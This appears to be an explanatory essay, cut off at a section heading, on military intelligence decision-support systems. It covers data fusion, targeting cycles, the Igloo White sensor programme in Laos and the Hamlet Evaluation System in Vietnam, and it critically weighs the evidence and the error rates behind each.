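# Decision-support systems in military intelligence, from Vietnam's sensors to AI-assisted targeting

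## What decision-support systems do in military intelligence

In military intelligence, a decision-support system is software that collects, combines, ranks or recommends information for the person who formally makes a decision, such as whom to watch, which house to raid or which building to bomb. The United States built an early and very large one in 1967, when it scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos and relayed their signals to computers. Since then, armed forces have used such software to trace phones in Iraq and Afghanistan, to pick out vehicles in drone video and, in Gaza, to rank people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. They want it because intercepts, images and reports arrive far faster than analysts can read them. Critics worry that officers who sign off on the software's conclusions may exercise little judgment of their own.

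Arthur Holland Michel's 2024 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, counts navigation apps and online shopping recommendations as decision-support systems. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) divides military systems into tools for awareness of the present, tools for planning and tools for prediction. Intelligence software mostly serves awareness, but when it proposes targets, it also does some of the planning.

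Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that the word "support" in the name assumes the software helps the person who uses it. That assumption needs to be checked case by case.

### How it differs from a weapon that selects its own targets

US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, restates that definition and adds that the policy does not require a "human in the loop", although officials often cite such a requirement. By contrast, according to the wording in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

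A decision-support system does not fire weapons. Suppose software ranks 500 names, an officer approves the top 50, and pilots strike them. Formally, a person selected each target, and the weapons were ordinary. The software counts as decision support regardless of how the officer chose or whether the officer had any means of disagreeing with the ranking.

Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons also share components. Holland Michel notes that a target-recognition program that now highlights a vehicle for an operator could do the same job inside a weapon that fires without one. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that software which nominates targets lets people offload the judgement about who should be a target. They think autonomous weapons raise this problem less often and mainly raise questions of reliability. That ranking is contestable, but it explains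 why a tool that falls outside the legal definition of an autonomous weapon can still deserve close attention.

### What each source can and cannot show

Intelligence comes from sources with very different limitations. Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008), in *Employing ISR*, described how US special operations forces used intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2004 and 2007. They called the enemy "low-contrast" because insurgents look like the people around them, whereas an airfield or a warship stands out. They wrote that signals could locate a target but might not establish who it was, video could follow someone without identifying him, and human sources could supply intentions but often not a precise location.

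Signals intelligence is intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, such as radar. An interpreter who hears a call may learn of a plan, but analysts usually have only call metadata, the record of a call or message (numbers, time, length, cell tower) without its content. Metadata shows which numbers are in contact, how often, and roughly where, but not who was holding the phone or why the two people were talking. A courier and a commander may leave the same trace as a plumber and a customer.

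To search this material, an analyst needs a selector, an identifier such as a phone number, SIM number or handset number. The SIM and the handset have separate numbers, so someone who swaps SIMs to hide may still be identifiable if he keeps the same handset. When a handset changes owners, its history also stays linked to its number.

Imagery includes satellite photographs, aerial photographs and drone video. It shows objects and movement in a place at a time, but not what people say or intend. Flynn and colleagues explain that video cameras good enough to follow one person see only a narrow patch of ground, so they are useless for searching a wide area. The crew needs another source to know where to look. Ground sensors, which react to vibration, sound or heat, can monitor a road all night, but a tremor at 02:10 is evidence only that something heavy went by.

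Human reports come from informants, patrols, prisoners and allied services. People can explain a plan or a family feud, which sensors cannot, but they can also lie, repeat gossip, or use a foreign army to settle a score. Captured phones and documents are also often a rich source, since they contain what the owner wrote for himself.

Repeated observation from any of these builds a pattern of life, meaning a person's or place's regular movements and contacts. According to Flynn and colleagues, video analysts who watched one man for long enough could recognise his gait, dress and way of parking. Such observation reveals a man's habits, but knowing whose habits they are still depends on someone having identified him correctly at the start.

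### Fusion, step by step

Intelligence fusion means combining reports from different kinds of source into one account of a person, place or event. Engineers define data fusion more broadly, as "the process of combining data to estimate entity states" (Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), where an entity can be a truck, a man, a militia or a battle. The result is an estimate, even when the software displays it as a solid dot on a map.

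According to *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, every stage of data fusion involves the same basic operations: putting the inputs into common terms, working out which observations belong to the same thing, and then estimating the state of that thing.

An informant says that a man called Abu Yusuf carries money for an insurgent group, and gives a phone number. A phone company's register lists the same number under the name Khalid Mansour, a mechanic. The records need a common format before they can be compared. The informant's handler left out the country code, which the register includes. One date has the day first and the other has the month first. One clerk wrote "Mansour" and another wrote "Mansur". Fixing these differences is dull work, and a mistake can pass unnoticed into all later analysis that relies on the records.

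The next step is entity resolution, which means deciding which records refer to the same person or place. Abu Yusuf is an informal name meaning "father of Yusuf", so Mansour could also be called Abu Yusuf. The shared number suggests they are the same man, but Mansour may have registered the phone for a cousin or sold it, or the phone company may have reissued his number to a stranger. An analyst would want to know whether Mansour has a son called Yusuf, whether the same handset has used the number throughout, and whether the phone is usually near Mansour's house at night. Software usually turns such clues into a match score and joins the records when the score passes a threshold.

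If the software wrongly merges the records, it attaches the courier's file to the mechanic, and every later report about the courier makes the mechanic look more suspicious. If it wrongly keeps them apart, the information about a real courier stays split between two files, each too thin for anyone to bother opening.

Once records are matched to their owners, analysts can look for connections between those owners. Link analysis represents people, phones, places and events as points joined by lines, to find groups and their key members. Centrality measures score how important each point is in the network, and different measures can rank the same people differently. Contact chaining moves outward from a known selector to its contacts, then to their contacts. The number of contacts grows quickly. If each phone has 50 regular contacts and few of them overlap, one selector leads to 50 phones and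 then to about 2,500.

The records also have to line up in time and space. Afghanistan is four and a half hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time, an offset programmers can easily get wrong. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre a minute, so a five-minute difference between a drone's clock and a phone network's clock puts the car five kilometres from the phone inside it. A cell tower record shows only the general area a phone was in, and in a crowded town hundreds of cars may have been in that area at the same time.

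The software then assigns scores. In a rule-based system, people write the criteria, such as how many points to add for a call to a known selector or a night visit to a watched house. Holland Michel's example of a rule-based tool is a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always gives the same output for the same input. Machine-learning software instead builds its own model from labelled examples. It can handle problems too complex for people to write rules for, but users may be unable to work out why it gave someone a particular score.

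In 2004, Llinas and colleagues outlined how software might help detect terrorist cells. An analyst uses data-mining tools to find the pattern of contacts, payments and travel in a known cell, generalises the pattern into a model, tests the model on other cases, and then sets software to look for matches in live data. Armies have long done this with tanks, which they can capture and measure. With terrorist cells, the weak step is generalising, because the model may be based on only a few cells that happened to get caught.

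Two error rates describe how well any such score separates the people it is meant to find from everyone else. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent people or objects that the system flags, and the miss rate is the share of real targets that it fails to flag. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces misses but raises false alarms, so whoever sets the threshold is choosing which error to prefer, even if they think of it as a technical setting.

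The last step is to display the results as a map, a link chart or a ranked list, which can hide a lot of uncertainty. In its observations on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC contrasts a plain description (this vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle) with an output that gives 85% confidence that it is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. The recommendation combines several judgements, and a user who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which of them was uncertain.

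Engineers sort all this into levels, using a model that the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research committee, drew up in the late 1980s. Level 0 covers signals and features, such as recognising a burst of radio energy as a phone. Level 1 covers individual things, such as where this phone is and whose it is. Level 2 covers relationships, level 3 likely outcomes, such as an attack on a convoy, and level 4 the system's assessment of its own performance. Steinberg and colleagues, some of whom have been revising the model for decades, say of it, "We made it up." The work need not follow the order of the levels, since data can skip levels or flow back down, and machine-learning software may infer a whole situation directly from raw measurements.

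### Combining evidence: a worked example

Scores from different sources are supposed to reinforce each other. How much they do so depends on a condition that is easy to overlook.

Take a district where 1 man in 1,000 is a courier for an armed group. For a man picked at random, the odds that he is a courier are 1 to 999. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in odds:

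odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence turns up among couriers as among everyone else. It equals (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate. Suppose half of all couriers show a certain calling pattern, and 1% of other men do. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, and the odds rise to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%.

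Suppose analysts then watch video and report suspicious stops for 60% of couriers and 3% of other men. Such a report multiplies the odds that a man is a courier by 20, to 1,000 to 999, or a probability of about 50%.

Heads are easier than odds. If the district has 100,000 men, 100 of them are couriers. The phone pattern picks out 50 couriers and 999 others. Of these, the video analysts flag 30 couriers and 30 others. So even with two strong pieces of evidence that are honestly independent, half the men who pass both tests are innocent. (That is for one district and a fairly high starting rate. Searching a whole country for a few dozen people is much worse.)

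The second multiplication was valid only if the video ratio of 20 holds *among men whose phones have already matched*. Suppose instead that the drone was over that house because of the phone lead, and the analyst, knowing this, mistook an ordinary stop at a garage for a drop-off. In the extreme case, the analyst would have flagged 60% of the matched men whether or not they were couriers. That gives 30 couriers and about 600 others, so the probability is again about 5%. The imagery would have added no evidence, even though the file would now list two sources. If the imagery added a little, with a true ratio of 3, the probability would be about 13%.

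This failure can arise from ordinary practice. Flynn and colleagues recommend that other sources direct the aircraft, and with such a narrow field of view it is hard to see how else anyone could use them. Pointing a scarce camera at the best lead is sensible, but it is a mistake to then count the video as independent evidence. An obvious precaution is to have the video interpreted by someone who does not know about the phone, and to show that person footage of ordinary men too, so that the calculation can include a false-alarm rate.

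Llinas and colleagues also warn that most common fusion methods treat all sources as equally reliable, which is often wrong. They suggest discarding poor data, giving it less weight before combining it, or changing the method of combination. These remedies help with bad sources but not with good sources that duplicate each other, as when one informant's story reaches headquarters through two agencies.

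### The targeting cycle

All this feeds the targeting cycle, the sequence armies follow from finding a target to striking it and studying the results. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint doctrine on targeting, divides the cycle into six phases. Commanders set objectives; staff develop and prioritise targets; staff analyse which weapons or other means would work; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and staff assess the result. Targets that appear at short notice go through a faster sequence within the fifth phase.

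Special operations forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used a tighter loop: "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, disseminate". Charles Faint and Michael Harris, both US Army majors, described it in *F3EAD* (Small Wars Journal, 2012).

1. Find: establish a starting point, which may be a name, a building or a phone. It often takes the form of a target nomination, the proposal of a person or object for attack or capture, before approval.
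2. Fix: pin the target to a place and time precisely enough to act. Flynn and colleagues report that more than 600 hours of surveillance went into tracking the network around Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, before the air strike that killed him.
3. Finish: capture or kill, though Faint and Harris also count a prosecution, or the disruption of a courier network.
4. Exploit: question prisoners and go through phones, papers and equipment, first on the spot and then at better-equipped centres further back.
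5. Analyse: turn what came out of the earlier steps into intelligence that someone can act on.
6. Disseminate: share it beyond the unit. Some units leave this step out of the name because they think it goes without saying. Faint and Harris think that is how information ends up locked in separate offices.

Unlike older models, which treated the strike as the goal, this model uses raids largely to collect material for the next raid, which is why Flynn and colleagues preferred capture to killing. Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD* (2025) summarises an article in which Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence company, still argued that the model treats targets as nodes in networks and that exploitation matters as much as the finish.

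These descriptions come from practitioners and admirers. Because the loop produces its own next targets, its mistakes can spread. If soldiers raid the wrong house, they bring back the wrong people's phones, and those people's contacts become starting points for finding more targets. Keith Dear made a related complaint in a 2014 comment beneath Faint and Harris's article, writing that because the process feeds itself, it "continues to run and run even as it under-delivers". A high tempo of raids is evidence that the loop is running, but it doesn't show whether the network is getting weaker.

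### Five functions of the analyst

Where does the software sit in all this? It helps to split the analyst's work into five functions.

- Searching is pulling the relevant records out of the store, for example every phone that was near a bomb site in the hour before the explosion.
- Linking is joining records to one person, and people to each other.
- Scoring is judging how strongly the evidence points to someone, or ranking many people against each other.
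- Nominating is putting a particular person or object forward for attack or capture.
- Approving is accepting or rejecting that proposal.

The ten cases, from the sensors of 1967 to the Iran war of 2026, differ in which of these tasks the machine performed, and each account describes its system in those terms. This is more useful than asking whether a system "uses AI", because a simple rule that generates a list of names is nominating targets, while a sophisticated neural network that transcribes phone calls only makes searching easier. Wood and colleagues draw their main boundary between processing intelligence and nominating targets, because they think a proposal to strike displaces human judgement far more than a summary does. They also concede that the two kinds of software can make the same mistakes. A false merge at the linking stage can get someone killed, as a bad nomination can,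 though more people have a chance to notice the error first.

The case for handing some of the work to decision-support systems is serious. The ICRC accepts that faster and wider analysis could help commanders meet their legal duty to take precautions, and Holland Michel cites an experiment in which a planning tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes. The time saved on planning could go into checking or into more strikes.

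Holland Michel worries most about the merging of functions. When people search, link and score separately, each has a chance to object. When software does all of it and presents one proposal, the person at the end can decide only whether to trust the system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is a particular risk when the output fits what the user already expected. Experimenters have tried to measure how strongly it affects human reviewers.

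The ICRC recommends, as a safeguard, that users be able to understand an output, challenge it, and check it against another source of information. As the courier example shows, the second source must be one that the first did not prompt.

Human approval is the formal step at which a person accepts or rejects a nomination. A reviewer can sign without thinking about the case, so the signature alone is poor evidence that the software was only supporting a human decision. Better evidence would be how long reviewers spent on each nomination, how many they rejected, whether they could open the intercepts and video behind a score, and whether anyone later checked who the people killed or captured actually were.

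## Igloo White: sensors and computers on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, 1967–1973

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a network of roads and footpaths running from North Vietnam through eastern Laos into South Vietnam. North Vietnam sent trucks, soldiers and ammunition down it, mostly at night and under jungle cover. In the summer of 1966 the Jasons, a group of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon, concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not cutting the flow south. They proposed a barrier of sensors and small mines, with aircraft attacking whatever the sensors detected.

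Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the work to begin on 16 September 1966. Gatlin (1968), in *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)*, describes a plan with two halves: a line of strongpoints on the ground across Vietnam, just below the demilitarised zone between North and South, and an air-supplied barrier stretching west into Laos. The Laotian half started on 1 December 1967 and took the name Igloo White the following June. (In South Vietnam itself, US computers held records of villages and suspects.)

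By July 1968 the mines had proved "relatively ineffective" and the sensors were used mainly for reconnaissance, according to *IGLOO WHITE, July 1968* (Caine, 1970). Gatlin and Caine were Air Force officers writing for Project CHECO, the Air Force's series of studies of its own operations. They were inclined to think well of the system, but their figures are often less favorable to it than their conclusions.

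### From the road to the printout

Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings along a road. Acoustic sensors, adapted from the Navy's submarine-hunting buoys, hung by parachute in the trees and transmitted sound. Seismic sensors sank into the ground and detected vibration. A later type, the ignition detector, picked up radio pulses from the spark plugs of petrol engines.

A string was useful only if the analysts knew where each sensor had landed. The slow Navy patrol planes first used to drop the sensors missed by an average of 262 to 715 metres along the line of flight, and enemy fire brought down three of the original twelve planes. Fast F-4 jets took over in 1968. The pilot flew straight and level at 550 knots while a camera photographed the ground at each release, so staff could locate each sensor to within about 40 to 60 metres.

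The sensors also failed quickly. Of the 886 that crews dropped in the anti-truck area of Laos up to 23 March 1968, only 177 were still working on that date. Some lasted longer than planned, which was also a problem because the equipment could distinguish only 837 different sensors. One acoustic sensor with an expected life of ten days transmitted for 55, occupying a code that the staff wanted for a replacement.

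EC-121s, ageing former Navy radar planes with crews of up to 22, circled above the sensors and relayed their signals to Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand. In the early days 40 to 60% of the data was lost somewhere along this chain, but by early 1969 the loss had fallen to about 17%. The Air Force also built a small relay plane designed to fly without a pilot, but always put a pilot aboard. In one version's first 1,500 hours, the autopilot failed twice, and either failure would have destroyed the aircraft if no pilot had been aboard.

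At Nakhon Phanom a unit called Task Force Alpha ran the Infiltration Surveillance Center, which by late 1968 had two IBM 360/65 mainframes. Every five minutes the computer printed a sheet covering the previous 40 minutes. Each sensor had a column showing its number of activations in each minute, up to six. Technicians listened to some of the sound and could have a number replaced with T for truck, V for voices or A for aircraft. From 1969 officers could also watch the data on a screen that refreshed every minute.

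A moving convoy makes a diagonal line on such a sheet, as one sensor after another starts to register. Bombs, gunfire, animals, thunderstorms and faulty sensors also make marks. In 1968 most of the people looking for the diagonals were lieutenants working eight-hour shifts.

### Working out a convoy from the times

Suppose four seismic sensors, A to D, are placed beside a road at 500-metre intervals from north to south, and each responds to trucks on the nearest 100 metres of road. The printout shows first activations at 02:10, 02:12, 02:14 and 02:16, and each sensor stays active for about two minutes.

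The order gives the direction, which is south. The speed is the distance between the first and last sensors divided by the time between their first activations:

1,500 metres ÷ 6 minutes = 250 metres a minute, or 15 kilometres an hour

A sensor stays active from when the first truck enters its stretch of road until the last truck leaves it. In two minutes the convoy moves 500 metres, and subtracting the sensor's 100-metre stretch gives a convoy length of 400 metres. That means five trucks if the drivers keep 100 metres apart, or three if they keep 200 metres apart. The officer could not tell which from the times alone and had to know how drivers on that road usually spaced their trucks.

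At that speed, a bombing point 2.5 kilometres beyond D is ten minutes away, so the first truck should reach it at about 02:26.

The sheet records whole minutes, so the six minutes between A and D could be anything from five to seven, and the speed anything from about 13 to 18 kilometres an hour. In a forecast 2.5 kilometres ahead, the convoy could therefore be anywhere along roughly 850 metres of road. The cluster bombs the Air Force used in these attacks covered about 900 metres, so the strike has a fair chance of hitting it. At 10 kilometres, the possible positions cover more than 3 kilometres, even if the convoy doesn't stop. Caine warns that sensors could not predict movement several hours or several miles ahead.

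### Calling the strike

At first, an officer who believed there was a convoy reported it by telephone or radio to an airborne command post. The command post might then send a forward air controller, a pilot who searched for the trucks by eye and directed the attack.

In November 1969 the Air Force added a faster method, Commando Bolt. At the control centre in Thailand, an intelligence officer and an experienced fighter pilot sat at two screens. When a sensor registered something, the pair compared its signal with those of neighbouring sensors or asked a technician to listen. If they agreed that it was a target, they switched to a map of the road. The computer moved a marker called a "worm" along the map at the convoy's calculated speed and kept updating the convoy's arrival times at fixed bombing points. The pair chose a point and a time, and F-4 crews bombed that point at that time using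 radio navigation, without needing to see the trucks.

It was hard to find out afterwards what the strikes had hit. Bad weather hid the results of 64% of the fast jets' strikes up to 14 January 1970. On one January night, crews reported four fires and one silenced gun from 23 attacks. Later photographs indicated 19 destroyed trucks, but nobody could confidently credit them to those strikes.

### What the Air Force's tests found

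Between December 1967 and 24 March 1968, the centre sent 3,964 target reports to the airborne command post. Pilots confirmed 446 of them, about 11%, and struck 370. The low confirmation rate is weak evidence of how often the officers were right, because many reports went unverified for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. According to Gatlin's breakdown of the 1,114 reports that went unverified in January, 328 came when strikes were already in progress nearby, 155 could not be checked because of bad weather, and 138 came when no controller was available. Only 374 went unverified because a pilot made no visual contact, and trucks could pull under trees before an aircraft arrived.

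The officers got almost no feedback. Every officer Gatlin interviewed wanted more, and Gatlin thought the lack of it made them less willing to report targets and less sure of the ones they did report.

Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war over Laos, later compared the officers' truck counts with those of pilots who had found the same convoys. The counts were close, though the officers tended to overcount large convoys slightly. The comparison supports the accuracy of the officers' counts, but it leaves out every case in which the pilot found nothing.

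A better test took place over ten days in January 1970, when forward air controllers carried receivers and read two strings of sensors themselves, so they could go and look at once. *Igloo White, January 1970-September 1971* (Shields, 1971) reports that they recorded 31 sequences that looked like trucks and checked 15. They saw 31 trucks, struck 13 and destroyed 11. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a good share of such sequences really were convoys.

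In spring 1971, Task Force Alpha tested ignition detectors by dropping 44 of them beside strings of seismic and acoustic sensors it already trusted. About 80% of the ignition detectors' activations matched convoys the older sensors had also registered. The evaluators attributed 8% to lightning and other weather. They described the other 12% as sequences the ignition detectors had missed, which they took to be diesel vehicles, whose engines have no spark plugs.

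The three figures add up to 100%, but they can't all be shares of the same total, because a missed convoy is not an activation. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, which would require a count of the minutes without trucks in which a detector could have gone off wrongly. The detections were checked against another set of sensors, and thunderstorms set off both kinds. Agreement between an ignition detector and a seismic sensor is still stronger evidence than agreement between two seismic sensors, because an engine's sparks and a truck's weight are separate signs of a truck.

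The ignition detector's clearest success was saving technicians' time. They had been sampling the microphones near suspected truck parks at random and finding trucks 6% of the time. When they sampled only where a detector had gone off, they found trucks 50% of the time.

### Khe Sanh and the automated battlefield

Defenders of the system point first to Khe Sanh, a Marine base in the north-west of South Vietnam that North Vietnamese troops besieged in January 1968. The Air Force diverted sensors to the surrounding hills within days. By 24 March the centre had produced 2,406 target reports for the area and passed nearly all of them to the Marines. The airborne command post recorded strikes on 471 of the reported targets, and the Marines confirmed firing artillery at 136, though Gatlin believed many more strikes went unreported.

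The US command in Vietnam judged the sensors "instrumental" in directing the bombardment that broke the siege of Khe Sanh. Gatlin wrote more cautiously that they "may have contributed substantially". Khe Sanh suited the sensors far better than the trail did. The besiegers had to stay near a known place, and the guns were already in range, so a sensor report could bring fire within minutes. But the American shells set off so many sensors that at first the officers could not log all the signals.

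General William Westmoreland had commanded US forces in Vietnam during the siege and was the Army's chief of staff by October 1969. That month, he drew on the new technology to predict that data links, computers and automated fire control would let armies find, track and target an enemy almost instantly. He thought the Army should be no more than ten years away from an automated battlefield, though officers in Thailand were still picking convoys out of printouts by eye that autumn.

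### The dispute over trucks

From November 1968, the Air Force ran a bombing campaign in Laos each season under the name Commando Hunt. Campaigns in the dry seasons, when the roads were passable, had odd numbers. Johnson, Joyce and colleagues (1974) collected the results in *Analysis of Tactical Intelligence Experience in Southeast Asia*, a study for the Pentagon's research agency.

| Campaign | Attack sorties | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | Estimated tons entering Laos | Estimated tons reaching South Vietnam |
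|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (1968–69) | 72,258 | 6,108 | 45,119 | 8,537 |
| III (1969–70) | 54,930 | 9,845 | 54,585 | 18,947 |
| V (1970–71) | 53,628 | 20,556 | about 59,100 | 7,135 |
| VII (first three months, 1971–72) | 16,964 | 5,721 | 17,932 | 1,100 |

The claims cover all aircraft, whether or not sensors helped them. Caine credits Igloo White with some input into about 25% of the trucks destroyed or damaged in the first campaign, but elsewhere in the same study puts the share at 15% of the trucks struck.

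Caine puts the whole truck fleet in Laos during the first campaign at about 1,300, with some 275 on the road at any time of night. The claims for those six months come to nearly five times the fleet. Such a total is barely possible, since North Vietnam could send new trucks and a damaged truck could return and be hit again, but it makes the claims a poor guide to how many trucks North Vietnam had left.

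Staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported in 1971 that other US officials commonly took about 30% off the Air Force's truck claims, and that a year's claims exceeded the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. A flat discount is a crude remedy. Taking 30% off the claim for the fifth campaign still leaves more than 14,000 trucks, over twice the undiscounted claim for the first. If claims rose because gunship crews had begun counting more generously, a fixed percentage would not reveal it.

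The sensor programme is commonly estimated to have cost about $1 billion a year, though any total depends on which aircraft it includes. The computers were a small part of this. In 1970 Task Force Alpha planned to give up one of its two mainframes and 187 posts, and expected all its cuts together to save about $4 million a year. Aircraft cost more. In January and February 1968 alone, crews flew 1,242 sorties to plant, protect and monitor sensors and mines, not counting attack sorties.

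### Why the counts could not settle it

Igloo White was meant to keep supplies from reaching the war in the South, but truck counts are an imprecise measure of how much it stopped. A wrecked truck may have been full of shells or on its way home empty, and a single truck might set off several strings of sensors in one night. Estimating tonnage from truck counts also requires assuming a load for each truck.

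A worse problem was that the estimates of tons getting through depended heavily on the sensors. Johnson and colleagues call Igloo White the best available measure of that traffic, but in April 1971 the sensor strings covered only 3.5% of the roads in Laos that trucks could use. North Vietnamese engineers kept building roads, adding 400 miles by that November, some of it in South Vietnam. Trucks that moved to a new road without sensors would disappear from the count, making the campaign seem more effective.

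The third campaign shows how easily such numbers could mislead. Caine, writing while it was under way, listed a drop in supplies getting through as one of the "clearcut improvements", from an estimated 29 tons a day in November 1968 to 12 in November 1969. Over the whole season, though, the estimate was more than double the previous year's, even as truck claims rose by 61%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that analysts may have improved their methods, that the earlier estimates may have been too low, or that the supplies may have been in southern Laos since before the campaign. If any of these is right, the yearly figures are not really comparable.

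Above all, nobody knew how many tons North Vietnam needed to deliver. The estimates for the seventh campaign looked the best, with only 6% of supplies getting through. At the end of March 1972, two months after those figures stop, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. The invasion shows that North Vietnam could still supply a major offensive, regardless of the estimated percentage. It doesn't prove that the bombing in Laos failed, because part of the force came straight across the demilitarised zone. Johnson and colleagues similarly conclude that the bombing imposed heavy costs and delays, but that enough supplies still arrived to sustain the war.

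### Countermeasures

North Vietnamese soldiers knew about the sensors. Captives and defectors told interrogators that guides on the trail described the devices and instructed them to walk slowly, whisper, and cut firewood instead of snapping it. If they found a sensor, they burned it, stabbed it with a bayonet, or jammed it upside down into the ground. Shields infers that they thought the sensors mainly picked up sound, since walking quietly does little to hide a truck from a seismic detector. All these informants were foot soldiers, so it remains unclear what the truck drivers knew.

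The Air Force found no sign that North Vietnam ever tried to jam the signals, though its planners had accepted in 1966 that the link to the aircraft was vulnerable. Most of the interference came from American aircraft jamming enemy radar. Johnson and colleagues also found little evidence of deception, but thought the sensors would have been easy to deceive. The lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think deception was rare, because a successful decoy would have looked to the officers like an ordinary convoy.

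### The case for the system

The best argument for Igloo White is that only its sensors worked around the clock in all weather. Photographs needed daylight and clear skies, and pilots could not watch every road. Johnson and colleagues found that the sensors helped commanders send pilots where traffic was heaviest. The most effective combination against moving trucks was a sensor to detect them, a forward air controller to confirm them and a gunship to attack.

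Gatlin adds that counting the truck kills attributed to sensors was the wrong way to judge them, because pilots often spotted the same convoy at the same moment. In the dry season of 1967–68, pilots already had more targets than they could bomb, so even a warning system that worked well would have added little. This is a fair defence of the sensors, though it also casts doubt on the decision to spend so much on finding more targets.

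### Who did what

The computers took over much of the searching. They stored and sorted the activations, and by 1971 a separate file held about 24,000 intelligence entries that staff could look up by stretch of road. People and computers shared the linking. The computer lined up the sensors by time, a person decided that four activations came from one convoy, and the computer then extrapolated the convoy's path. People did the scoring, since the computer gave no probability that a sequence was a truck, and officers nominated the targets.

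People also still approved the strikes, but with less verification of the targets. In 1968 a pilot normally had to find the trucks before anyone bombed them. Under Commando Bolt, two officers at screens could judge the evidence, choose the target and set the time of attack. In July 1971 Task Force Alpha created "acoustic targeting areas", where it could request a strike based on sound alone, without first sending a plane to look or take photographs. By the end of that month it had 27 such areas and had called two strikes. Shields reports that the results of those strikes were unknown.

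## The Hamlet Evaluation System and the Phoenix files: scoring villages and listing suspects in Vietnam

Inside South Vietnam, American officials cared less about trucks than about which villages the government held and who in them worked for the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. They used computers to track both. The Hamlet Evaluation System graded settlements from January 1967, and a national police database later listed suspected members of the Viet Cong's political organisation. Unlike the truck sensors, which reacted to something physical, these systems stored people's judgements about other people, which the computers could add up but not check.

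### Eighteen scores for every hamlet

A hamlet was a small settlement, and an average village contained about five. South Vietnamese officials had been reporting on hamlet security since 1963, and a joint system with the Americans followed in 1964. McNamara thought it inadequate and told his analysts to produce a better one. *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023), the US National Archives' guide to the surviving files, explains how the new system worked.

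Each month the American adviser in a district filled in a worksheet on every hamlet where the government had some control. It covered 18 indicators, nine on security (attacks, defences, insurgent activity) and nine on development (schools, medical care, public works). He scored each from 1 (worst) to 5 and noted how confident he was. A computer in Saigon combined the scores into a letter grade.

| Total score | Grade | Official description, in brief |
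|---|---|---|
| 81–90 | A | Adequate defences, no known insurgent organisation |
| 63–80 | B | A threat remains, but defences partly work |
| 45–62 | C | Infrequent harassment |
| 27–44 | D | Some insurgent taxation and terrorism |
| 18–26 | E | Insurgents effective, little government presence |

In the reports, A, B and C hamlets counted as "relatively secure" and D and E hamlets as "contested". Hamlets under Viet Cong control received no score and were counted separately.

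Security and development counted equally, which could produce odd ratings. If an adviser gave a hamlet 2 on all nine security indicators and 3 on all nine development indicators, the total was 45 (18 + 27). That made the hamlet a C, or "relatively secure", even though its security scores alone would have made it a D, or "contested". Lowering one public works score to 2 would have cut the total to 44 and made the hamlet "contested". The overall letter did not show the gap between security and development, but careful readers could find it in the separate scores that the reports also gave.

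Pentagon analysts defended the mixture in 1967, arguing, according to NARA, that the weight on social and economic progress might capture lasting gains better than a measure of military protection would. Their argument was reasonable, because a garrison can keep a hamlet quiet for a month and then leave.

The workload was a more basic problem. The 1967 file holds records for more than 12,000 hamlets in an average month, spread over about 230 districts, or about 50 hamlets and up to 900 scores a month for each adviser. The file also records whether American or Vietnamese officials had visited the hamlet that month, and "none" is a permitted entry.

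### The 1970 redesign

The Simulmatics Corporation, working for the Pentagon, compared the advisers' reports for April 1967 with the opinions of residents, hamlet chiefs and its own field teams. It found that advisers applied different standards, so one might give a C where another would give a D. Such differences distort comparisons between districts more than comparisons over time, as long as the same adviser does the grading. But American tours usually lasted about a year, and a new adviser's different standard could look like a change in the hamlet.

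The Pentagon responded with the Hamlet Evaluation System 1970, whose data begin in July 1969. Advisers now supplied facts, and a program calculated the grade. The files have fields for answers to 82 questions about each hamlet and 86 about each village. One question was whether insurgents had attacked local defenders, and if so, whether they used small arms, mortars or a ground assault. Another was whether the market sold anything besides rice and fish sauce. Advisers answered some questions monthly and others quarterly. The files repeated the quarterly answers in the months between, so part of a monthly grade could be two months old.

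The program grouped the answers into 19 subjects, such as enemy military activity, education and law enforcement, and combined these in stages into an overall grade. Experts had judged how much each subject should count, and the program used Bayesian probability analysis, the same rule as in the courier example, to turn their judgements into grades. The same caution about overlapping evidence applies, because "no attacks" and "no armed insurgents in the houses" may both reflect the same quiet month. Some answers certainly counted twice, such as whether any household owned a television, which fed into both the information score and the economic score.

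The redesign improved the system by giving every district the same formula, but the formula still relied on different observers. An adviser who had not visited a hamlet had to get his facts from someone else, often a local official.

In January 1971 the Pentagon changed the formula again to give more weight to political matters, including the Viet Cong's organisation and terrorism. The new formula could change a hamlet's grade even if nothing had changed on the ground. The staff kept calculating the older rating alongside the new one.

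The computer scored each hamlet from 1 to 5, with fractions, and rounded the score before printing it. Hamlets at 2.49 and 2.51 therefore appeared a full grade apart. The difference could matter a great deal to residents, because the Air Force used hamlet security as one factor in allocating its weekly preplanned bombing missions.

### The Phoenix files

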